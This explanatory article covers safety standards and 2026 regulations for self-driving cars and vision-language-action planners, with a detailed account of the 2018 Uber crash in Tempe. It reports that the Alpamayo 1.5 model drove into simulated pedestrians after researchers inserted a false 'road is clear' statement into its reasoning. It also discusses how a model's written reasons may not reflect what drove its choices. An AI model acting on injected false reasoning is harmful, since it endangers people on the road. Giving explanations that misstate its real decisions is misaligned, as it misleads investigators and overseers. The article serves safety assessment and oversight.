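The model's stated reasoning can help developers choose which simulations to review first, but it is harder to use as evidence in a safety case. To cite it as evidence that the car brakes for the right reasons, the developer would need to edit the reasoning text in experiments on the exact release in the car and show that the car's path follows the meaning of the text. If it does, inaccurate text becomes another hazard the safety case must address. Alpamayo 1.5 hit simulated pedestrians when Nguyen and colleagues inserted a false statement that the road was clear. The more a car depends on its text, the stronger the evidence must be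 that the text is accurate.

### Standards for machine-learned parts

UL 4600 is UL's voluntary standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case made up of claims, argument and evidence, as well as some specific engineering work, such as keeping a log of hazards. Its requirements also cover the reliability of machine learning and sensing. It sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk and does not prescribe any technology, so a developer can meet it with a planner that produces no text.

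Outsiders may learn little from a claim of conformity to ANSI/UL 4600. Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and traceable, and that the developer does not have to publish the safety case.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the network that processes its images fails to recognise a person in heavy rain. Developers who follow the standard look for conditions that trigger such failures, test the dangerous scenarios they know about and search for others. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronics and software. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that these two standards are insufficient for self-driving cars and adds UL 4600 and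 ISO 5083 to fill the gap.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI in road vehicles. Under it, developers set safety requirements for the AI component, control the data used to train and test it, and build an argument that the component meets those requirements. An explanation method could provide evidence for that argument, but the standard does not require a written reason for every manoeuvre.

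### Three meanings of process

Regulators usually use "process" to mean the developer's engineering process, such as how the company looks for hazards and approves a new release, while researchers who study VLAs mean the model's own reasoning. A company can do well on one and badly on the other, for example by following an excellent engineering process but building a car whose reasoning nobody understands. Besides evidence about the engineering process, crash investigators need the car's recorded data, including what its sensors detected and when it braked.

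The table shows what the main rules covered in early December 2026, including some that were not yet in force.

| Rules | Performance evidence | Engineering process | Recorded data | Model's reasons for each decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulations | Tests and a safety case | Audited | Required | No specific requirement |
| EU type approval | Tests and a safety assessment | Audited | Required | No specific requirement |
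| US federal framework | No approval test for automated driving | Voluntary guidance | Crash reports required | No requirement |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Safe and legal driving | Duties on the responsible company | Powers to require data | No specific requirement |
| China's national standards | Required behaviour and tests | Builds on the UN draft | Required | None known |

### The rules in late 2026

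In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved two closely related sets of rules on automated driving systems. UN Regulation 185 is for places that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. The other, a global technical regulation (GTR), is a template that countries including the United States, China and Canada can choose to adopt into their own law (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

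Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of countries object. The official notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so.

Both sets of rules require the car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must submit a safety case, test the system in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and report significant safety events after launch. Authorities also audit the manufacturer's safety management system. Simulators and other test tools must meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). A correction described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of UN regulatory papers, requires the data recorder to store camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it.

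These rules set a target level of performance, but the proof of meeting it is largely an argument that authorities review. Lawyers can therefore fairly describe the rules in ways that seem opposed. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* calls them performance-based, whereas Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts their "safety assurance" approach with explicit performance metrics. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

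Manufacturers also have to decide what "competent and careful" means in practice. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance under which they would explain how they determine and apply that standard (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). The guidance would not require the car to explain its manoeuvres.

The EU's 2022 type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles already include audits, tests, reports from vehicles in use and data recording. Inside Global Tech expected the EU to add Regulation 185 to this system soon after the regulation was adopted. The EU's AI Act leaves the safety of cars mainly to vehicle law, so it does not directly require a car's planner to explain its decisions.

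The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited comments on the UN template, but the country would need its own rule-making to adopt any of it. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance in July 2026, may include chapters on safety cases and data recording, and is accepting comments until July 2027. Companies already have to report certain crashes, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

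The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an authorised car to drive safely and legally. The government must write safety principles that aim to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also creates powers to obtain data from companies and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, not to assign blame. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

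China published its mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. It will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative at the UN said it builds on the UN draft with more detailed provisions. For example, when a car that needs no human on standby has to abandon its journey, it must stop in a safe area if possible, or at the roadside or in its lane if a failure is severe. A test can check whether the car does this without examining why. A separate Chinese standard covers the data recorder.

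Regulators are still considering how to handle AI models that go directly from sensor data to driving decisions. In October 2026, Japan proposed that UN experts examine these end-to-end systems because their decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce, and the root cause of a crash can be hard to find. Japan wanted the experts to identify the problems before deciding whether new requirements were necessary. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the next phase of UN work will include at least two rounds of amendments.

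### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, had been looking down towards her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, used the car's logs to find out what the software had detected. The table summarises the sequence in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

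| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
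| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software detected the woman early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the history of her movement, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

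The logs also make it possible to estimate when the car could last have stopped. It was travelling at about 20 metres a second. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and could increase it by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. The stopping distance was therefore

25.7 + 15.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 42 metres,

where 25.7 metres is the distance covered while the braking increased and 15.1 metres a second is the speed at the end of that period. The car would cover 42 metres in 2.1 seconds at its original speed. The radar had detected the woman 3.5 seconds before that last opportunity, but the software recognised the emergency only when it was too late.

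Even then, the software suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. When the delay ended, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

Uber learned from these details what to repair. It changed the software to keep an object's movement history after reclassification and to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

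Uber's crash record had given little warning of the fatal crash. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. At the 2013 US average, human drivers would cause about 0.006 deaths over that distance, so the fact that Uber's cars had not killed anyone earlier was almost no evidence that they were safe. In the 18 months before the fatal crash, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

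A scenario test could have revealed, without any logs, that the software failed to anticipate people crossing away from crosswalks. This failure should have been easy to find, because operators had occasionally encountered such crossings and Uber trained them to deal with them.

The NTSB mainly criticized people and Uber's engineering process. It determined that the probable cause was the distracted operator's failure to monitor the road, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision contributed. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

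The investigators asked NHTSA to require companies that test automated cars on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment. NHTSA (2020) responded to this recommendation, and its guidance on automated driving is still voluntary.

### Why a log can be better evidence than a sentence

If a VLA had been driving in Tempe and had written "keep speed because the cyclist is staying in the next lane", the sentence would have resembled the log entry from 2.5 seconds before the impact. It would have been much weaker evidence, however, because it might have had no effect on the path the VLA chose. In Uber's software, the logged classification was an input to the path prediction, and investigators knew the rule connecting them.

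The classifications in Uber's log also came directly from the software that was tracking the woman. A VLA that failed to detect her might have written that the road was clear. That explanation would sound reasonable, but investigators could not tell from it whether the failure began in the model's sensors, perception or planning.

Logs are not always this informative. Uber's software had separate stages for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning a path, so investigators could follow an error from one stage to the next. An end-to-end model may have no equivalent record of how it classified an object. A display like the one in Motional's CW-Net, where the planner must use the concepts shown, is closer to Uber's log than a free-text explanation is.

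For a VLA, the most useful record would let investigators rerun the model under the same conditions. They would need the exact software release, every camera frame and past position the model received, and any random numbers used to generate the path. They could then change the sentence or remove the bicycle from the images and see whether the car would have braked. In the Tempe crash, seven seconds of images would have covered the whole period from when the radar first detected the woman to the impact, but images alone may not be enough to reproduce a VLA's decision.

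### Should explanations be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory explanations worry about crashes that nobody sees. Balcombe (2023) described the "Molly Problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone, with no witnesses. The question is how the car's software could explain what happened.

In *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organisation with 69 member countries, recommends designing AI systems to explain how specific inputs led to specific decisions. The purpose is to stop known risks from returning. It also wants compulsory incident reports and regularly changing scenario tests, so it does not treat explanations as a replacement for evidence about performance.

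An international AI standard defines an explainable system as one that can express the important factors that influenced its results in a way people understand. A vision-language-action model that cites a pedestrian does not meet this definition if the pedestrian had no influence on its path. A car could therefore comply with a law that only required it to produce reasons, without meeting the standard's definition of explainability.

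Some companies that call for explainable decisions also sell technology to provide them. Larkin (2026), in *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving*, writes that manufacturers must demonstrate that every decision is logical, traceable and lawful, which is more than the UN rules require. The article promotes a system from Ignite, a software venture of the car-parts supplier FORVIA HELLA, and Samsung-owned Oxford Semantic Technologies. The system turns traffic laws into machine-readable rules and checks the car's behaviour against them.

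Auditors could check each step of such a system's reasoning, which they cannot do with a VLA's sentence. But its conclusions can still be wrong if the facts it receives are wrong. In the Tempe crash, it might have received a report of a stationary unknown object outside the car's path and correctly concluded from that report that the car did not have to yield to a pedestrian.

Supporters of performance-based rules would judge a car by how safely it drives and let manufacturers choose how it makes decisions. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of automated-vehicle safety quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomed the UN rules for setting uniform performance requirements without favouring a technology. Under this approach, a car that reasons in vectors faces the same tests as one that writes out its reasoning in sentences.

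Regulators can get more informative performance evidence by measuring near misses as well as crashes. GlobalAutoRegs describes a European Commission study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a research dataset. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to a possible collision had an AUROC of 0.832. Such measures could reveal dangerous driving without an account of the model's reasoning, but a car can keep a safe distance for most of a journey and then fail to recognise a pedestrian.

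Manufacturers also have a commercial interest in performance-based rules, which let them keep more of their designs secret and change them more freely. The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through audits of how companies manage data, development, testing and updates. This would avoid AI-specific product tests and new approvals for model updates. The developer would still need to test the updated model, since even a well-run engineering process can produce a planner that relies on the wrong cue.

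If manufacturers had to be able to reproduce a car's decision after a serious crash, investigators could find out which changes to the input would have made the car brake, even if the model had produced no written explanation. This requirement would address some of the reasons for making explanations compulsory, without dictating the system's design.
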